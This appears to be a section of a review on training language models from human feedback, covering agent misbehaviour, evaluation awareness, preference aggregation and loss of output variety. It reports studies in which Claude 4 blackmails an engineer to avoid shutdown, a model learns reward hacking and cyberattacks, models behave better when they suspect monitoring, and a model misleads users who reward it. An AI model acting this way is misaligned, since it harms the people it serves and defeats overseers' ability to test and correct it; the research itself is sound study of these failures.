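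The 2026 updates also addressed requests that look harmless until one reads what came before them. Someone might describe a plan to hurt a person in one conversation and ask an ordinary-sounding question in the next. A rater who sees only the second exchange cannot know about the plan. OpenAI trained a separate model to write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT receives only when they are relevant to a serious risk. For GPT-5.5 Instant, safe-response performance across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In over 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes.

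### Agent work

An AI agent might read a company's email, edit files or run programs, and it can cause harm without anyone making a harmful request. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) found that after safety training on chats, models behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed in a similar way. In a fictional test, the model, working as an email agent, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed the engineer. The team considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had taught it, or the safety training had left a gap.

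The team concluded that the misbehaviour came mostly from a gap in the relevant safety data, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AI. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that the rewards had caused it. The evidence is good but indirect, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

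The team tried the obvious remedy of training on cases like the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided those means. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

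| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 | 3 |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | 1 |

Training on good actions alone helped surprisingly little, even though every example resembled the test. Explaining the reasons helped much more. The advice data contained only chats, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data of the other kind on a test that required the model to act. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave. Chat data can therefore affect agent work, but its quality matters a great deal.

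The difference was larger in the separate audits. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that covered other situations, while the model trained on advice did best in them overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed.

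The reward model was weak in the same situations as the policy. When the team used it to select training examples, the results were even worse than with an AI judge that only checked whether the model had avoided the unethical action. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. Optimising the policy further against this reward model could not have fixed the weakness.

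In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents about different specifications.

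The experiments used Anthropic's own tests and mostly its small and medium-sized models. The team does not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in December 2026, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

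Missing feedback is not the only cause of misbehaviour by agents. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an experimental model, Hacker-Opus, that learned to reward hack. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents. If they are right, faulty rewards for completing tasks taught the behaviour, and human feedback failed to remove it.

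### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in one and badly in the other. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model to show how training can produce this split. They first trained it to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A.

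Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on identical questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero. The model had not lost any knowledge. Training had rewarded Alice, who refuses everything labelled B, and no reward depended on the model's answers to B questions. The team also proved that, if the characters stay fixed, continued training eliminates every character that earns less than the maximum reward in training, however well it behaves elsewhere. The experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not that it is common, because the team planted the two characters deliberately.

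Ordinary models can also behave differently when the setting changes. The overview on ICLR Blogposts describes models that give safe answers in one question format but not in another, and models that state a value but act against it in a concrete scenario. It cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that some models behaved better when they inferred that someone was monitoring them.

Models now commonly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure alone does not show that this suspicion made the model behave better. Researchers also need the rate in ordinary use, because a model that was just as suspicious during real work would have no basis for treating the two differently.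 Ulurmak and Kurban likewise argue that claims about test awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring rules.

Tests can also miss a problem because they do not include the situation that causes it. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. OpenAI found a similar gap when staff made limited use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The model showed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Limited use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test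 for, but only after they have happened, so the first users must be few and their use monitored closely enough to catch them.

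## Whose preferences are learned, and the loss of variety

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who is asking. When raters want different things, that score is a compromise between their preferences, and developers seldom choose deliberately how to weight them.

### What one score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with hidden context, the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread equally over all pairs.

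Suppose that 60% of people rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A fitted reward model would rank B first, about 0.3 points above A, although most people prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving B about 21 times as often as A. If C had never been in the data, A would have won 60% of the comparisons, and the policy would give A about 58 times as often as B.

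Nobody's opinion of A or B changes between the two cases. C affects the ranking because B always beats it. With C included, A ranks above B only if more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. The learned ranking therefore depends on which answers the raters compared, and in RLHF a language model usually writes those answers.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. It also says the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a policy can give a vast range of related answers and changes while developers collect data. Another known weakness of Borda count is that voters can gain by lying. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

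Borda count also doesn't account for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers without information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though a minority badly needs the information. The team proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Borda count matches that ranking when disagreement is only random noise that affects every answer alike.

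Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters judged one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for them.

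The team also tested the reward models on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model, which took a value near the bottom of each answer's predicted range as its score, made this error 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The team did not train a policy with any of these reward models.

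### Whose opinions the models match

The 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT could not represent everyone who would use it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion poll questions. It scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's probabilities for the options matched a group's answers. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for both very conservative people and liberals. The later text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, scored 0.66 for very conservative people and 0.72 for liberals.

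The feedback-trained model matched both groups less well, and the drop was larger for conservatives. The match worsened partly because the model tended to put nearly all its probability on one option, such as over 99% on approving of Joe Biden, whereas real groups are divided. The two models differed in more than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after each stage of training. In one test, models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base model Mistral was right about 8% of the time, whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. One round of supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference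 training then changed accuracy far less, so most of the gap between dialects came from the supervised fine-tuning.

Training also moved the models' opinions closer to those of Americans, relative to those of people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences, so human raters cannot be the whole explanation. A bias in the reward model does not always reach the policy. The Starling reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the policy trained with it did not seem to pick up this bias.

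### Preferences that the choices hide

Recruiting more varied raters helps only if the answers they compare include ones they want. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the comparisons cannot reveal this difference in preferences.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often. They surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The team had written the answers to differ along two dimensions from research on global values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security ("survival") to an emphasis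 on individual autonomy. They then placed the answers of 21 language models on the same scales.

People in every country varied widely, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular and individualist end. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. Participants could also choose an ordinary Llama answer, but the main analysis excluded those choices, so it may exaggerate the gap.

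The usual way to collect candidate answers is to sample them independently. When the team did this, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The variety among candidate answers made a large difference to training. PRISM is a dataset of conversations about values, with demographically balanced raters and answers from 21 models, and the team calls it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. Yet four standard methods, including DPO, struggled to learn any of the four values from PRISM's original answers. All four methods did much better when the team replaced those answers with sets that one model had written to differ from each other.

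The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see where raters disagree. Governments have also begun to collect such data. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots in French. Votes on the site show the usual bias towards certain styles and can also reflect how quickly each chatbot replied.

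### Preferences that the user states

When the prompt itself states what the user wants, hidden context cannot explain a reward model's errors. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models in this easier situation. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as formality or technical detail, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. One prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

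The best reward model, a large Qwen model that ranked all four answers at once, gave the top score to the matching answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the model kept the same ranking across all three wordings in only 16% of cases. A much smaller Skywork reward model was almost as accurate (49.16%) and kept its ranking in 58% of cases.

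Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the "wrong" choices may be defensible. The test also covers only English and only style. But a reward model that often misses an explicit request for plain language is unlikely to infer an unstated preference reliably.

### How one score narrows the answers

Optimisation can turn a small majority into near unanimity. In the earlier example without C, the policy matches the raters' 60–40 split at β = 1 but gives A 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

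Variety can shrink even when two answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that feels familiar, as psychologists have found people do in other settings. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α · log π₀(y | x)

where π₀(y | x) is the starting policy's probability for the answer, which stands in for familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

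π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. If the starting policy produced one joke ten times as often as an equally good one, the trained policy produces it a hundred times as often as the other. The effect is smaller when the familiarity bias is weaker or β is larger.

To look for this bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure predictability.

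This is good evidence that predictable text gets higher ratings, but the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of α reflects real merit. The estimates also use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they can't be used directly to predict how much variety training will remove.

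### How similar models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1–0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

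Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar just from sharing a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

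Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied than the models'. When Schaeffer's team asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, but human writers have also compared time to a river since antiquity. The team tried to collect a human baseline from crowdworkers but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

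### Where training removes variety

Comparisons of finished models also cannot show what caused the similarity. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, RLHF made a model's summaries more alike than supervised fine-tuning did, but later work finds that supervised fine-tuning can have the larger effect. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the open model OLMo 3 through training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

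| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning (points) | Change in DPO (points) | Change in reinforcement learning (points) | Variety left (% of base model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93 |

Think learned from the worked answers of just two teacher models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. Instruct started from Think's supervised version. Further training on examples from more sources restored some variety, but DPO then removed it. Preference training accounts for about a third of the loss of variety in Instruct and very little in Think. AI judges or fixed rules chose most of the preferred answers for both models, so human raters played only a small part.

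Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the team compared only correct answers, just 38% of the loss remained on a programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. The loss was especially large on PRISM's prompts about values, where Think lost 78% of its variety. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike.

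### Getting variety back

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, often does little to restore variety. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to pick evenly among several options gave the same one in over 94% of calls. For some prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve that lead, but the odds in favour of that option would still be over 1,000 to 1.

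Changing the request works better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks for, say, five jokes and their probabilities instead of one joke. This increased variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, however, most of the gain came from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all possible answers, or slightly worse.

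Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt made the most common idea less frequent. Its share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% when they asked for startling imagery in the voice of a poet, or for something other than the obvious choice. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team did not test the quality of the metaphors. Still, these results count against the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that changes made when a model is used cannot be enough to restore variety. Their evidence was that switching off a model's reasoning did not do so, which reveals little about the effect of other prompts.

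Prompts can bring out only what the model can still produce, and most users will not think to use them. Developers can also preserve variety during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to explicit markers in the input. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the dataset of the same name, keeps several correct approaches available during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. More variety is not always better, since someone who asks twice about the maximum dose of a medicine should get the same answer.

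### One standard or several

A shared reward model has advantages. Some disagreements come from mistakes. If one rater notices a bug and another misses it, a model should not learn to give the second rater broken code. Some preferences should not be served at all. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example, and warn that models that adapt to a user's opinions could create echo chambers. Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which can protect others, because a system that gave strong feelings full weight could favour a small group with extreme demands.

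Much of the disagreement among raters reflects their tastes or circumstances, and averaging their preferences serves some people badly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each item in their dataset, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Training with separate reward models for different groups, or for each user, could in principle produce answers that tell a student from a low-income family about grants.

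Group membership is a crude guide to what someone wants. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023) found that a model predicted people's survey answers better from their demographics and past opinions together than from demographics alone. Three relevant past opinions were about as useful as 16 random ones. A new user has no such history, and it is difficult to train a system to ask for it. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system trained with reinforcement learning was supposed to discover each user's preferences, but it asked eight users with quite different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

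Personalisation can also make sycophancy worse, because it removes the moderating influence of other raters. Suppose 30% of users, when they are wrong, choose an answer that agrees with them over a correction 80% of the time, and the other users do so 30% of the time. Agreeing answers are then chosen in 45% of all comparisons. Training against the shared reward at β = 0.5 would reduce an agreement rate of 10% to about 7%. Training against a separate reward for the first group would raise that group's rate from 10% to 64%.

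In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned through training to mislead only the 2% of users who rewarded it. This targeting was much weaker when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on rubrics for particular values, so the risk depends on what the personal reward measures. A sensible compromise is to let users choose tone, length and level of detail, while holding facts and safety to a common standard. The two are not always easy to separate, since a grieving person who wants a reply that affirms their faith is asking for more than a change of tone.
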